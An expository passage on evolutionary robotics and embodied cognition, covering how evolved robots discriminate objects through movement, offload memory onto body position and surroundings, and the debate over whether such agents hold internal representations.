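On Nolfi's account, when the robot turns left near the cylinder, its new position relative to the cylinder produces sensor readings that make it turn right, and the next readings make it turn left again. Similarly, moving forward leads to readings that make it back off. These movements form an attractor, a repeated movement to which the robot returns after a small disturbance. Near a wall, however, a left turn leads to readings that produce another left turn, so the robot keeps turning until there is nothing in front of it and then drives away.

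The four rules can't be the whole explanation. If the cylinder is on the robot's right, a left turn leaves the cylinder further to the right, so by the rules the robot should turn left again, as it does at a wall. Nolfi calls the rules a rough classification and stresses that the exact strength of each reaction determines whether an attractor forms.

A hypothetical controller shows how differences in turning strength can let a robot tell objects apart. The robot has four on-off sensors. Two point almost straight ahead, one slightly left and one slightly right, and the other two point diagonally outwards, one on each side. When a front sensor detects something, the robot turns one step towards that sensor's side. When a diagonal sensor detects something, the robot turns three steps towards the opposite side. If several sensors detect something at once, the robot adds their turns together.

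| Object | Sensors that respond | Resulting turn |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder, slightly to the right | right front | 1 step right |
| Cylinder, slightly to the left | left front | 1 step left |
| Wall, nearer on the right | both front, right diagonal | 3 steps left |
| The same wall after that turn | right front, right diagonal | 2 steps left |
| The same wall after another turn | right diagonal | 3 steps left |
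| Nothing in range | none | straight on |

When the robot faces the cylinder, the cylinder is too narrow to reach the diagonal sensors, but the wall is wide enough to reach them. If a bump turns the robot slightly left while it faces the cylinder head-on, only the right front sensor responds, so the robot turns right and faces the cylinder again. If the same happens at the wall, the left diagonal sensor stops responding while the other three still respond, so the robot turns further left. The same weights therefore correct the turn at the cylinder and amplify it at the wall.

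Ambiguous readings cause this robot few problems. When a wall is barely within range, perhaps only the right front sensor responds, and the robot turns towards the wall as it would towards the cylinder. As the robot gets closer, a diagonal sensor also responds, and the robot turns away. The robot doesn't have to identify the object from a single reading, because its wrong response to an ambiguous reading leads to a clearer one.

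The example also shows how much the strengths matter. If the diagonal sensors turned the robot by half a step instead of three steps, the second turn at the wall would be half a step to the right, and the robot would hover at walls too.

The made-up controller has a direct strategy, but it also relies on width, so it would hover beside a post of any shape as narrow as the cylinder. A cue-conflict test with a narrow piece of wall could show whether the real Khepera would do the same.

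Nolfi found the attractor by plotting the robot's movement instead of its responses. He placed the robot at random positions, let it run for 500 steps of 0.1 seconds each, and drew an arrow for its movement at each angle and distance from the object. The arrows showed that the robot stayed in a small region beside the cylinder but moved away from the wall. Someone who had only held the robot still and recorded its responses to each object would have found two overlapping sets of motor commands, and might have concluded that it couldn't tell the objects apart.

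In a strategy like this, the body matters as much as the network. Pfeifer and Scheier describe the Didabots, simple robots with a sensor on each side and a network that turns them away from whatever a sensor detects. In an arena full of polystyrene cubes, the robots push them into clusters within about 20 minutes. A Didabot doesn't detect a cube straight ahead, so it pushes the cube along until another cube at the side makes it turn away. When the sensors are moved to the front and the network is unchanged, the robots mostly avoid the cubes and no clusters form. Moving a sensor is therefore a useful test for a direct strategy, although it might also disrupt an agent with an internal representation.

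### Two patches of an image

A camera delivers far more information than a few infrared sensors, but evolved robots don't necessarily use much of it. *Seeing the Light* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1994) describes controllers evolved at the University of Sussex for a robot that hung from an overhead frame, or gantry. Motors moved the robot as if it had two wheels, and a rotating mirror gave its camera a view in the direction it was facing. The genotype specified the control network and the size and position of three circular patches in the camera image. The network's only input from the camera was the average brightness of each patch, on a scale from 0 to 15.

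The robot had to approach a white paper triangle on a dark wall and ignore a white rectangle next to it. It earned points for getting closer to the triangle, with a bonus when it was very close, and lost points for being near the rectangle. The population had only 30 members because every trial took place on the physical robot, and one generation took about an hour and a half. Controllers that approached the triangle from all four starting positions evolved in about 15 generations, or roughly a day.

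Those 15 generations built on earlier evolution, though. Harvey and colleagues had first evolved robots to approach a white strip 150 cm wide, then one only 22 cm wide, and they started the triangle task with the final population from the narrow strip. On the wide strip, two runs from random populations had made little progress in 15 generations, so the researchers picked one robot whose behaviour looked interesting and restarted with a population of its clones. This produced very fit robots in fewer than ten generations.

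The best controller for the triangle uses only two of its three patches. The robot drives straight when patch 2 is bright and patch 1 is dark, and rotates in every other case.

Suppose the robot starts facing the dark wall. Both patches are dark, so it rotates until patch 2 falls on something white. If that is the edge of the rectangle, the robot starts to move towards it, but as it approaches, white fills both patches and the robot rotates away, towards the triangle. The triangle also grows in the image as the robot approaches, and brightens patch 1. But the patches are placed so that a very small rotation makes patch 1 dark again while patch 2 stays bright, and the robot continues almost straight ahead. This presumably works because a triangle narrows towards the top, leaving dark wall where a rectangle has white paper. The network has feedback connections and could have internal state,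 but the switching rule depends only on the present brightness of the two patches.

The rule doesn't involve counting sides or corners. The paper triangle and rectangle were both 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high, so the rectangle had twice the triangle's area. A rectangle half as wide would have the same area as the triangle, and the robot might well drive up to it. The fit controllers were reliable from many starting points near the far wall, but this only tested them on different positions, not different shapes.

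### Reflections, daylight and a software error

In the same experiments, some controllers evolved for the narrow strip relied heavily on visual features other than the strip, which the researchers hadn't intended. When Harvey and colleagues started these robots from new positions, or replaced the strip with a moving white cylinder, the robots tended to chase spots of light reflected on the walls. Every trial during selection had started in the same corner, facing one of four directions, so a bright spot in a constant place could guide the robot as well as the target did.

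Controllers also failed when the lighting changed. Those that worked during the day did not work at night under artificial light, and those evolved at night failed by day. Each robot's evaluation lasted only about three minutes, so no robot experienced both conditions. Harvey and colleagues screened the gantry from most of the daylight and planned to vary the lighting within each trial. Only varying the lighting would select for robots that can cope with such changes.

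The robot also had touch sensors, but a software error switched them off. In the controller that was best at following the moving cylinder, one of the touch inputs had become a source of random noise between 0 and 0.25. The network fed this noise into two feedback loops, which made the robot turn on the spot whenever it faced something dark. The robot searched for the target by turning this way. Correcting the error could therefore have disabled the search, so anyone who repairs a fault in a test rig should retest the evolved controllers.

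That same controller was otherwise one of the most robust. It coped with new starting positions, smaller targets, targets of other shapes and the moving cylinder, none of which it had met during selection. Controllers evolved on the narrow strip without a first stage on the wide strip did much worse in such tests, though Harvey and colleagues point out that they had too few runs to draw a statistical conclusion. Only the tests under changed conditions, not the fitness score, separated the robust robots from the ones that chased reflections.

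### How movement simplifies a problem

In *Trading spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1997) offer an account of what makes a discrimination hard. In what they call a type-1 problem, a certain value of some input usually goes with a certain answer, so the pattern shows up in the direct statistics of the input. In a type-2 problem, the answer depends on a relation among the inputs, and the pattern becomes visible only after the learner suitably recodes the data. The number of possible recodings is unlimited, so an unguided learner is unlikely to find the right one.

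They illustrate this with six cases, each with two inputs and an answer that is 1 if the inputs differ by exactly one and 0 otherwise. To add movement to the example, suppose the inputs are an agent's distances to two landmarks ahead of it, A and B, and one step forward reduces both distances by one. The agent steps forward if B is 2 away and stays still if B is 1 away.

| Distance to A | Distance to B | Correct answer | Distance to A once B is 1 away |
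|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before the agent moves, the distance to A is useless by itself. Each of its three values occurs twice, once with the answer 1 and once with 0, so the best guess is right in three cases out of six. Guessing from the distance to B is slightly better, with four right out of six. After the movement, the distance to A alone gives the right answer in all six cases, because 0 and 2 always go with 1, while 1 and 3 always go with 0. By walking, the agent has in effect subtracted one distance from the other without needing memory. This works because the step changes both distances but not the difference between them.

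Scheier, Pfeifer and Kuniyoshi (1998), in *Embedded neural networks*, argued that robots can turn type-2 problems into type-1 problems by moving. Clark and Thornton had looked for this recoding inside the learner, such as when it uses earlier learning to filter new data. Pfeifer and Scheier apply the argument about movement to Nolfi's Khepera and to Beer's agent, which scans an object before responding.

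They measured the effect on a robot they had designed rather than evolved. This Khepera had a gripper and had to learn to collect cylinders 1.5 cm across and leave alone cylinders 4 cm across, which were too heavy to lift. Three simple processes (move forward, avoid obstacles, turn slightly towards anything at the side) together made it circle any object it met.

When a robot circles an object, its turning speed depends on the object's width. If a robot with a radius of 2.5 cm keeps a gap of 1 cm, its centre follows a circle of radius 4.25 cm around a small cylinder and 5.5 cm around a large one. At the same forward speed, it turns about 29% faster around the small one. The robot can measure its turning speed from the difference between its two wheel speeds, so it doesn't need to interpret a pattern across eight sensors.

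Pfeifer and Scheier also estimated how many independent dimensions the infrared readings had. They found four for readings from randomly chosen positions, two while the robot approached an object and one while it circled. Circling helps because the little variation that remains between objects reflects their size. Having fewer dimensions does not always make the task easier, because a robot that stays far from everything also gets very uniform readings. No one has measured this for the evolved wall-and-cylinder robots, though Pfeifer and Scheier suspect they would show similar regularities. *Two Examples of Active Categorisation Processes Distributed Over Time* (Ferrauto, Tuci and colleagues, 2009) cites the work of Scheier and colleagues and a 2002 study by Nolfi and Davide Marocco as showing that agents can greatly simplify a discrimination task by the way they act.

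*Model-based learning problem taxonomies* (1997) finds a fundamental fault in the definition of type 1 and proposes that a problem is learnable in this sense if the learning machine can represent the statistics of its environment. The difficulty of a problem would then depend on the learner as well as the data. This fits the robots, where changing the body or behaviour also changes the data. Vinter and Perruchet (1997) object that Clark and Thornton don't distinguish between succeeding through simple statistics and knowing the abstract relation that defines a type-2 problem. The agent in the table gets every answer right, but nothing in it represents the difference between the two distances. If it couldn't walk, it would be back to guessing from the distance to A.

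### Rats' errors without a map

In experiments in the 1980s, rats that had learned which corner of a rectangular box held food often searched the diagonally opposite corner, even when markings or smells distinguished the two. The box has the same shape when viewed from either corner, so a rat facing either one has the long wall on the same side. A common interpretation was that rats have an internal map of the shape of their surroundings. Orazio Miglino and Henrik Hautop Lund evolved Khepera robots for a similar task, and the robots made the same kind of error even though their controllers had no map.

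A robot can make the error with very simple behaviour. If it starts in the centre of a box three times as long as it is wide and drives in a circle whose radius is slightly more than half the box's width, it always reaches a long wall first, whatever direction it faces at the start (ignoring the robot's size). The circle never takes it much more than one width from its starting point, and the short walls are one and a half widths away. If it then turns left and follows the wall on its right, it ends up in one of two diagonally opposite corners, depending on which long wall it reached. The length of the walls affects the outcome, but the robot never measures or stores it.

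Two very different mechanisms can produce the same errors, so the errors are not good evidence that rats have maps, though rats may still have them. A better test would separate the two explanations, for instance by starting the animal away from the centre, where a fixed curve would lead to the wrong wall but a map would still work.

### What movement can't do

The diagonal corners are an example of perceptual aliasing, in which two situations call for different actions but give the same sensor readings. A reactive agent must act the same way in both. Movement helps if that action leads to different readings in the two situations and the agent can still do the right thing from there. The wall and the cylinder meet both conditions. A plain rectangular box fails the first because it looks the same when rotated 180 degrees. Every path from one corner has a matching path from the opposite corner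 with identical readings throughout, so even an agent that moves and has memory can't tell the corners apart without an extra cue.

Other tasks require information that was available earlier but no longer is. Nolfi describes a wheeled robot that travels repeatedly around a small maze. At some point it crosses a black disc, which is there for only a limited time, and on later laps it has to signal when it returns to that place. Once the disc is gone, nothing marks the place, so the robot can't recover the information by changing its route. The evolved controller solved the task with two internal neurons whose activations changed slowly. Each type of sensor reading pulled the activations towards a different resting point, but the robot always moved on before they reached it. Their values therefore depended on the type, order and duration of earlier readings, which was enough to distinguish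 one location from another.

Comparing two objects that an agent can't see together also seems to require memory. Rohde (2010), in *Multisensory Perceptual Discrimination in Evolved Networks and Agents*, evolved agents with four distance rays that had to look at two objects one after the other and indicate which was larger. Their recurrent networks could have stored the first object's size, but none of 20 evolutionary runs produced a reliable comparison. Most agents judged a single object as "big or not" and ignored the other's size.

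If both sizes are drawn evenly from the same range, an agent using this shortcut, which calls the left object larger whenever it is above the middle of the range, is right three times out of four. Rohde presented each pair in both orders and gave credit only if both answers were right, which reduces the shortcut's expected score to one half. Even that score was enough to stop evolution from getting past the shortcut. Many agents used movement to judge the one object more effectively, so active sensing can also improve a shortcut. In a version without movement, where the networks received both sizes directly, seven of 20 runs succeeded, so the failure doesn't show that such agents are unable to compare sizes.

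Many tasks call for both movement and internal state. Ferrauto and colleagues analysed a simulated arm and hand that had to tell a sphere from an ellipsoid by touch. The sphere had a radius of 2.5 cm, and the ellipsoid differed only in having one radius of 3 cm. The hand had ten touch sensors that registered only whether there was contact, and a CTRNN with eight internal neurons controlled the arm. The fitness function rewarded the agent for touching the object and for giving clearly separate outputs for the two shapes, but not for any particular way of exploring them. The best agent told the shapes apart almost perfectly. In one of its two starting positions it relied on touch alone, and they examined this case.

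Ferrauto and colleagues let the agent handle the ellipsoid in 180 orientations and the sphere equally often. For each moment of the trial, they took every touch pattern from the ellipsoid and checked whether the most similar other pattern also came from the ellipsoid. The share that did was about 0.5 at the start, as it would be if the patterns were completely mixed. It rose to about 0.9 halfway through the four-second trial and stayed there. The hand's movements had made the two shapes much easier to distinguish. But at every moment some patterns occurred with both shapes, so no rule that used only the current pattern could have matched the agent's performance. They conclude that the agent integrates a sequence of patterns over time.

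Sensor noise probably caused part of the remaining ambiguity. Each touch sensor gave the wrong value 5% of the time, so the chance that all ten were right at a given moment was 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The agent may have combined evidence gradually, or waited for one clear pattern and remembered the answer. Both strategies require internal state. Disturbing the internal neurons at different times, as in the kick test on the circle-and-diamond agent, could help show which one it used.

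The same researchers evolved a moving eye that had to recognise five letters in various sizes, seeing only part of a letter at a time. The best agent was right 94% of the time. Its eye usually came to rest on one part of the letter or cycled among two to six places. The pattern was similar for the same letter in different sizes. The eye movements separated the letters slightly better than the images did, but neither separated them completely, so this agent too had to combine what it received at different moments.

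## Memory tasks solved with the body or the surroundings

An agent sometimes has to act on something it can no longer sense. It can store the information in its controller, or it can move to a position that depends on the information and later act on what it senses from there. Even a reactive agent can use the second method, which is a kind of offloading, meaning that information is kept in body position or in the surroundings instead of in the controller.

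### Comparing two objects that fall in turn

In 2008 Williams, Beer and Gasser published a study of agents evolved to respond to the relative size of two objects. The objects fall one after the other, and the agent must catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. The agent can't succeed by learning which sizes to catch, because it should catch a medium-sized object after a large one but avoid the same object after a small one. The first object is gone by the time the agent must choose.

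Beer reports in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems* that both largely disembodied and strongly embodied strategies evolved. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (2021) describes the embodied kind. Some agents moved far enough from the first object that their position indicated its size, and they were about as accurate as the others. A fully disembodied agent would stand in the same place whatever the first object's size, so its neurons' activations would have to store the size.

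Simple geometry shows how position can do this job. Suppose both objects fall along the same vertical line, and after a first object of width W₁ the agent stands W₁/2 + 10 units from that line. The nearer edge of a second object of width W₂ is then

10 + (W₁ − W₂)/2

units to the agent's side. Now take a slanting ray that is 10 units to the side at some height. When the second object reaches that height, it touches the ray if it is wider than the first object and misses the ray if it is narrower. After a first object 30 units wide, for example, the agent stands 25 units from the line, and an object 24 units wide misses the ray by 3 units. After a first object 20 units wide, the agent stands 20 units away, and the same second object touches the ray. One sensor reading gives the answer, and no neuron has to store a size. The evolved agents may have used a different rule, but any rule of this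 kind needs a position that depends on the first size and a sensor reading that depends on the position.

### Following the information

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the first object's size S and some part X of the agent or its surroundings, it is

I(S; X) = Σ p(s, x) log₂ [p(s, x) / (p(s) p(x))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. If there are four equally likely sizes and the agent stands in a different place after each, its position carries 2 bits about the size. If it stands in one place after the two smaller sizes and in another after the two larger ones, the position carries 1 bit. In the embodied agents of Williams and colleagues, position carried nearly all the information there was about the size.

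To find out how the information got there, an analyst has to compare successive moments. A project at Indiana University, described on the grants website Grantome, set out to build measures for this. One is information gain, I(S; Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁), which is the information X carries about the size now beyond what it carried a moment earlier. Swapping the two times gives the loss, and gain minus loss is the change in I(S; X). Another measure builds on transfer entropy, which is how much one part's past helps to predict another part beyond that part's own past, and so indicates the direction of the flow. The project also planned a way to trace a state back to the flows that produced it.

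For two idealised agents, the trace would look like this:

| Stage | Agent that offloads | Agent that stores the size internally |
|---|---|---|
| First object in view | sensors, then neurons, then position | sensors, then neurons |
| Between the objects | position | neurons |
| Second object in view | sensors, already combined with the second size | neurons, where the second size joins it |

Information flows from the agent's position back to its sensors through the world, so an analysis of the network alone would miss it. *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks* (Lungarella and Sporns, 2006) used data from real and simulated robots to show that measures of information flow can detect the effects of motor output on sensory input. These measures can also reveal what different networks have in common. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* cites models of how a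 nematode steers by salt concentration, in which networks with very different parameters all had the same pattern of information flow.

But the agent may not use this information, as with the width signals in Fitzpatrick's interneurons. An agent that stores the size in its neurons may also drift a little further after large objects, so its position would carry information about size that it doesn't use to decide.

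### Robots in a branching maze

The T-shaped maze is a standard test of memory for robots. A robot drives up a corridor, passes a signal on the left or right, and must turn to that side at the junction, where the signal is out of view. Ziemke and Thieme found in 2002 that a reactive robot can solve this task. The robot drives towards the signal while the signal is in view, then follows the nearer wall round the corner.

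Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, made the maze harder by adding a second junction, which gave it four possible destinations. Two green signals in the first corridor indicated which way to turn at each junction. Corridor lengths and the robot's starting position and direction varied between trials. Fitness depended on how close the simulated robot got to the right destination.

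The study compared three controllers. The simplest connected the sensors directly to the motors. The second added six internal neurons whose activation partly carried over from one moment to the next, and the third added feedback connections among those neurons. Evolution was run ten times for each controller, and the best robots were then tested in 600 trials each. A robot that always drove to the same destination would succeed in 25% of trials.

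| Controller | Success of the best robot | After a move to a position that leads elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connections only | 71.7% | almost always went where the new position led |
| With internal neurons | 92.8% | almost always went where the new position led |
| With internal neurons and feedback | 96.3% | reached the original destination in 60% of cases |

The three sets of ten robots did not differ significantly, so the table shows what each controller can do rather than what it usually does.

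The reactive robot stored the signals in its position and direction. After two signals on the right, it drove along the right side of the corridor and turned right at the first junction because the right wall was nearer. Its position after that turn led it to turn right again. After a signal on the right and then one on the left, it ended up near the middle of the corridor. It still turned right at the first junction, but starting the turn from the middle brought it to the left side of the next corridor, where it turned left. Carvalho and Nolfi trained a small network to predict the destination from the robot's position and direction 40 cm before the first junction, and the network was correct 84% of the time.

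Each route has its own basin of attraction, a set of positions and directions from which the robot ends up at the same destination. The robot's ordinary steering corrects small bumps, so the information lasts as long as the robot keeps driving, but only if the basins are far enough apart. The reactive robot often failed on the left-then-right sequence, slipping into the route for two left turns in 46.7% of those trials.

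The second controller's results show that improved performance does not establish memory. Its internal neurons raised the best score by 21 percentage points, yet when Carvalho and Nolfi moved this robot, it went where its new position led, as the reactive robot did (98% of cases for the two robots). The neurons helped the robot reach the signals from a more consistent position, filter out noise and keep the routes further apart, rather than storing the destination in a form that could override position.

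The feedback robot did have an internal copy of the route, but only briefly. If the experimenters held the robot in its new position for one second before letting it drive on, it recovered in only 20% of cases. After three seconds, it never recovered.

### Whether offloading prevents internal memory

Earlier researchers had argued that reactive solutions trap evolution. Once a population has a reactive strategy that works fairly well, the first steps towards memory may lower its score. If so, removing that strategy should help memory evolve.

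Carvalho and Nolfi first narrowed the corridors to 29 cm, which left the robot 6 cm of space on each side. Most of the evolved robots reached only one of the four destinations, and the two best reached three. In a second experiment, they kept the wide corridors but knocked the robot 3 to 9 cm sideways and turned it by up to 15 degrees, about three times a second on average. The robots that evolved under these conditions did much worse than the original ones, even in tests without the knocks.

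The experimenters got better results when they displaced the robots in only half the trials. The best robot then evolved an internal memory good enough to recover from most displacements, even after the experimenters had held it still for three seconds. In that run, the robots learned to handle ordinary trials before they could handle trials with a displacement. Carvalho and Nolfi conclude that offloading came first and helped internal memory evolve.

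One robot had both offloading and internal memory, which is good evidence that offloading doesn't prevent internal memory. The claim that offloading promotes internal memory is less secure. A trial with a displacement requires everything an ordinary trial does plus a recovery, so robots would probably succeed in ordinary trials first even if offloading didn't promote memory. One result also seems to count against this claim. Robots that evolved for 2,000 generations without displacements, which gave them plenty of time to learn offloading, and then for 2,000 with them did not do significantly better than robots that had displacements throughout. But with ten runs in each group, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

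Carvalho and Nolfi give two reasons why offloading evolved every time. First, a robot that turns according to an internal state must also avoid walls, and it has only noisy distance readings for judging which should take priority at each point in the junction. A robot in the correct basin doesn't have to switch between the two. Second, selection favours preparing for a turn early. A robot that drifts left before a left turn makes the turn more smoothly, and over the generations this drift can start earlier and earlier, until the robot begins it while still seeing the signal and there is no delay between signal and response. Carvalho and Nolfi think a purely internal solution to this maze may not exist.

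### Marks in the surroundings

An agent can also leave information behind as it moves. Carvalho and Nolfi cite a 2011 study by Chung and Choe of reactive agents that drop markers and use them to find the way home. The markers serve as memory and, unlike the agent's position in a corridor, stay in place when the agent moves.

Ants coordinate similarly by laying scent trails. Biologists call this communication through the surroundings stigmergy. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv evolved simple controllers for a task of this kind and measured the flow of information with the mathematics described above. In their description, sensors extract information from the environment and motors "imprint" information on it.

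In the experiments in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), agents wrote information to their environment and read it back without an explicit objective to do so. Features that the agents could not change also worked as external memory, as long as seeing one revealed something about where the agent had been. An agent may therefore depend on a landmark it didn't make, and fail when someone removes it.

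### Tasks that need less memory than they seem to

It makes sense to check whether a task requires a piece of information before asking where an agent keeps it. Gallagher and Beer designed a task that seems to require the agent to remember where an object will land. Square objects 10 units wide fall at a speed of 1, and the agent has to be underneath when they land. All its sensors switch off permanently as soon as it moves faster than 0.01, so it must watch first and then move to the right place without sensing.

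This rules out storing the object's location in body position, because a blind agent can't read its position. But the location need not be stored anywhere in the agent. The agent's outermost ray points 15.75 degrees to the side. An object at horizontal distance d crosses that ray at height d/tan 15.75°, and at a speed of 1 this is also the time it has left to fall. If the agent then starts moving at a speed of tan 15.75°, or about 0.28, it covers the distance d by the time the object lands (ignoring the object's width). This works for all the distances used in selection, from 10 to 110 units. The agent has to retain only its direction of travel, which is one bit, because the time at which it starts moving determines how far it travels before the object lands.

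The evolved agents watched the object for a while and then moved with a single burst of motor activity, which died away when they reached the right position. They apparently didn't rely on timing, because an agent that did would have kept moving. Letting the trial continue after the object lands would distinguish the two strategies, which the score at landing can't do.

Two of the three evolutionary runs succeeded, with typical errors of about 12 and 15 units on random trials. The less accurate agent had learned to stop only at a handful of fixed positions, although it scored better than the other on the six distances used in selection. Gallagher and Beer left open whether one neuron or a group of neurons held the location.

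Random trials can make a task look more demanding than it is. Goldenberg and colleagues analysed 100,000 random trials of their two-circle task, which they had expected to require both short-term memory and selective attention. In 31% of the trials, the nearer circle landed first and the other was still in view, so an agent without memory could catch both. In 39%, the second circle was out of view when the first landed, but in 78% of those cases the agent could find it again by continuing in the same direction. An agent that always did this and handled everything else perfectly would fail in only 8.4% of all trials.

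One of their agents behaved much like this. It caught both circles in 97% of the trials where this strategy works, but in only 46% of those where it had to turn back. The agent did need some internal state, because a symmetrical reactive agent stands still when nothing is in view. But one bit for the direction is much less information than a memory of the second circle's position.

The trick can succeed in at most 91.6% of trials. Goldenberg and colleagues' best agent with only two interneurons caught both circles in 97% of trials, so it can't have relied on the trick alone. Anyone who designs a memory test can work out such limits in advance by listing the simplest strategies and counting the trials each would solve.

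### Moving the body, resetting the network

If the task does require memory, two interventions can show where the agent stores that memory. Both take place during the delay, after the cue has gone and before the agent acts.

In the first intervention, the experimenter runs one trial with each cue and stops both during the delay, then moves the agent from the first trial to the position and direction it had in the second, leaving its network untouched. The other intervention leaves the body in place and resets every neuron to its starting value. Copying in the activations from the second trial is better than resetting them, because the experimenter can then predict a particular wrong answer rather than just a failure.

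| Moving the body | Resetting the network | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| changes the decision | has no effect | The body's position holds the information. |
| has no effect | changes the decision | The network holds it. |
| changes the decision | changes the decision | The agent needs both, or one of the interventions disrupted something else. |
| has no effect | has no effect | Body and network each hold a copy, or the information is elsewhere. |

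If neither change alone alters the decision, making both at once can help explain why. If the decision then changes, there were two copies of the information. If it still doesn't change, the agent may be relying on a mark, a landmark or a difference in timing, or its decision may not depend on the cue at all.

Carvalho and Nolfi moved the robot but did not reset it. A reset would not affect their reactive robot, which has no internal state. For the robot with feedback, a reset alone would probably do little, because its position would still lead it to the right destination. Moving and resetting it together should eliminate the 60% recovery.

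The relational task allows a more exact prediction. An agent following the rule in the worked example would stand half a unit further out for every extra unit of width. Moving it 3 units outwards after the first object and before the second should therefore make it respond as if the first object had been 6 units wider. A shift of that size would be much stronger evidence than a general drop in accuracy.

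Both interventions need controls. Moving the agent to where it stood in another trial with the same cue should not change its decision, and neither should copying in the activations from such a trial. If either does, the procedure itself is disrupting the agent's behavior. The measure also has to suit the task. Moving one of Gallagher and Beer's blind agents 20 units to the left would make it stop 20 units too far left, even if its network held the whole memory, so the test should compare how far the agent travels rather than where it stops.

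The agent's response soon after the change is the most informative, because body and network keep affecting each other. In the maze, the internal copy faded within three seconds of the move, presumably because readings from the new position overwrote it, so a later test would have missed the copy. After a reset, sensor readings from the body's position may instead restore the old activations. Recording the neurons just after the reset would show this, and briefly holding the sensor readings constant would prevent it.

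## Testing whether an agent represents its world

Moving an agent's body and resetting its network may show where the agent keeps a piece of information, but these tests don't settle whether that information is an internal representation. Researchers disagree about what a representation has to do, so two of them can accept every test result and still reach opposite conclusions about the agent.

### Four criteria and one agent

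The weakest criterion for representation is that some internal state correlates with a feature of the world. Many researchers also require that the agent use the state, so that changing the state affects behaviour in the same way as changing the feature would. Others add that the state must persist when the feature is out of view, since an agent has little need to represent something it can see. An even stricter criterion is that the state can be wrong about the feature.

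The circle-and-diamond agent that Fitzpatrick analysed gets a different verdict under each.

| Criterion | What the tests found | Does the agent represent width? |
|---|---|---|
| A state varies with the feature | All five interneurons varied with width | Yes, in five neurons |
| Changing the state changes the choice | Kicks to two of the five did so, during one brief period | Yes, briefly, in two neurons |
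| The state outlasts the view of the feature | A late change of shape left the choice as it was | Possibly |
| The state can be wrong | A kick made the agent treat a diamond as a circle | Only if the state is about width in the first place |

After a late swap, the agent acts on a width it no longer senses. The network may be storing the choice, or the agent's position relative to the object may be sustaining it. Resetting the network just after the agent commits would help distinguish these explanations.

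Errors in representation are harder to identify. When a kicked agent catches a diamond, its neurons are in the wrong state for the object's width. When the agent flees from a wide circle, the same neurons are in the right state for the object's width but the wrong one for its shape. A researcher has to decide what the state represents before counting its errors, because the wiring diagram doesn't determine that.

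### Whether the observer invents the representation

Cliff and Noble ask for more than these four criteria. They follow Harvey in treating representation as a relation among four things: someone uses a sign to represent a thing to someone else. The letters "mast", for example, stand for nothing in particular without writers and readers. English writers use them for a pole that carries sails, and Serbo-Croat writers use them for fat or ointment.

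When a researcher tells a colleague that a neuron's activity stands for a diamond, the researcher is the sign's user and the colleague is its audience. If the researcher says that the agent itself uses the sign, some part of the agent has to read it. Cliff and Noble warn that this risks putting a small observer inside the agent, whose own workings would then need explaining. They conclude that the representations people ascribe to evolved machines may be illusory. At best, they argue, "representation" is a placeholder for a mechanism that nobody has worked out yet, and researchers can drop the word from the explanation once they understand the mechanism.

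The regress is a problem only if the reader inside the agent is as capable as the whole agent. A motor neuron that responds to a stored bit reads it in the relevant sense without understanding anything. A complete causal account also does not make a higher-level description false. Even if an engineer traces every current in a pocket calculator, one of its registers still holds the number 7. But Cliff and Noble are right that a correlation recorded by an observer does not show that the agent uses it.

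They also hold that a representation must be able to misrepresent, and that the evolved visual machines they reviewed could not. They borrow an example from Brooks and Stein, in which a wire in a robot carries a voltage whenever something red is in view. The voltage may represent red to an observer, but for the robot it is the presence of something red, and nothing else inside the robot could conflict with it.

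Their argument extends to animals. A gannet dives for fish at up to 24 metres per second and must fold its wings just before it hits the water. It can't steer after the fish once its wings are folded, but it breaks them if it folds them too late. The bird can time this without working out its height and speed from a model of the scene. As it descends, each point on the water drifts outwards in its view, and the point's distance from the centre of this expansion, divided by its outward speed, gives the time to impact at a constant speed of descent. For example, if a point 10 degrees from the centre moves outwards at 20 degrees per second, impact is about half a second away. Cliff and Noble deny that the gannet represents anything when it does this. But under the working definition used so far, a neuron that carried this quotient and triggered the folding would represent the time to impact.

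Both sides could agree on every detail of the bird's nervous system and still disagree, so the dispute is partly about the word "representation", as Cliff and Noble concede. They want an operational definition, a procedure an outsider could use to establish whether a system uses representations. Until there is an agreed definition, they consider the arguments for and against representations in evolved visual systems equally unsound.

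### Knowing the difference

Beer argued in his 2003 paper that the agent distinguishes circles from diamonds over time, and only when its network is in its particular body and the environment where it evolved. He denied that the network alone "knows" one shape from the other. The velocity maps support this view, because the agent's choice depends on how it moves through them.

However, an agent that needs its body to get information may still have that information afterwards, just as a person needs eyes to find out that a ball is red but knows it with their eyes closed. Beer's remark is about how the agent makes the distinction, and it leaves open whether some state of the network carries the distinction once the agent has made it.

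Clark raises another difficulty, which is that people can judge one thing and do another. A child playing the same task as a video game might make a move, know at once that it is a mistake, and be unable to take it back. Adults do something similar when they read a "Do Not Flush" sign and flush anyway. Beer's agent can't show this gap between judgment and action, because its movement is the only sign of any judgment. Clark suspects that an agent with such a gap would turn out to have inner states that code for the presence of a circle or a diamond. The idea of error would also mean something for that agent, since its judgment could be right while its action failed.

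Clark admits that this may look like moving the goalposts. An experimenter can at least test for the gap by giving an agent an extra output that signals which object is present and has no effect on its movement, then looking for trials in which the signal is right and the movement is wrong. Such trials would not be enough to show a stored judgment, because two separate reactive pathways, one to the signal and one to the wheels, could produce the same mismatch.

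### Representation-hungry problems

The critics of representation had mostly studied tasks in which the agent can sense what it needs. In *Doing without representing* (1994), Clark and Toribio called a problem "representation-hungry" if the agent has to deal with something absent or non-existent, or with a highly abstract property. They thought such problems would be harder to solve without representation. A robot that must return to a charger it can't see has the first kind of problem. A robot that must carry a customer's paid-for goods out of a shop has the second, because those goods need not share any look, shape or smell. Clark and Toribio also placed representation on a continuum of degrees and types, rather than treating it as simply present or absent.

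The branching maze shows that the absence of what a task concerns is not enough to force an agent to represent it internally, since a reactive robot could usually reach the right destination by using its position. How much a problem requires internal representation therefore depends on the agent's body and surroundings as well as on the task.

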